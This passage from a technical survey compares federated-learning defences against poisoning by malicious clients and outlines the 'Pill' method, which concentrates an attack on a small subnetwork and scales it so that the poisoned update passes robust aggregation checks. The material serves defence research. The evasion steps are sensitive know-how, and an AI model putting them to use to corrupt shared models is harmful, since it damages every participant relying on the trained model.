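| FedLAW | A limit on f | 10–40% | No |

The results for FedLAW and FLTrust come only from fixed attacks. The results for mixing and ProDiGy are slightly stronger evidence, because the attacker adjusts the strength of its attack to the aggregation rule, but it never changes its method.

DnC, ProDiGy and CRAFT all held up against attacks that had defeated Krum and the median. All three penalise something that colluding clients share, whether a direction, a lack of spread or a regular pattern. To avoid the penalty, the attackers have to add back individual noise, which leaves them less room to attack. But clients that never coordinate need not share these features. ProDiGy did worst against reversed gradients, which need no coordination, and these defences were not tested against XFED's non-collusive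 attack. DnC, ProDiGy and EnCAgg also average many surviving updates, so a false update that gets through does less damage than it would under Krum. Only the defences with a trusted reference, FLTrust and EnCAgg, might withstand a Byzantine majority.

An attacker can also strengthen the fixed attacks. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that some of a network's parameters matter more than others. Their method picks a small connected part of the network, the "pill", and runs an existing attack on that part alone. It inserts the result into an estimate of an honest update, cuts the pill's links to the rest of the network, and adjusts the magnitudes of both parts until the combined update looks normal. The pill changes shape during training, which makes it harder to trace.

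They applied this to reversed gradients, Fang and colleagues' two attacks and Min-Max. The server used one of nine rules: the mean, median, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, DnC, FLTrust, FLAME, or FLDetector, which checks each client's updates against that client's past updates. On average, the modified attacks more than doubled the model's error rate compared with the originals, and in some cases raised it sevenfold, both when clients had similar data and when their data differed. These multiples can be misleading, since a rise from 2% to 4% counts the same as one from 40% to 80%.

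Guo and colleagues' attacker estimates the honest update, so an attacker that saw the real updates should do at least as well. DnC may be especially exposed because it checks only a sample of parameters. If a pill covers 1,000 of a million parameters, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of those 1,000.
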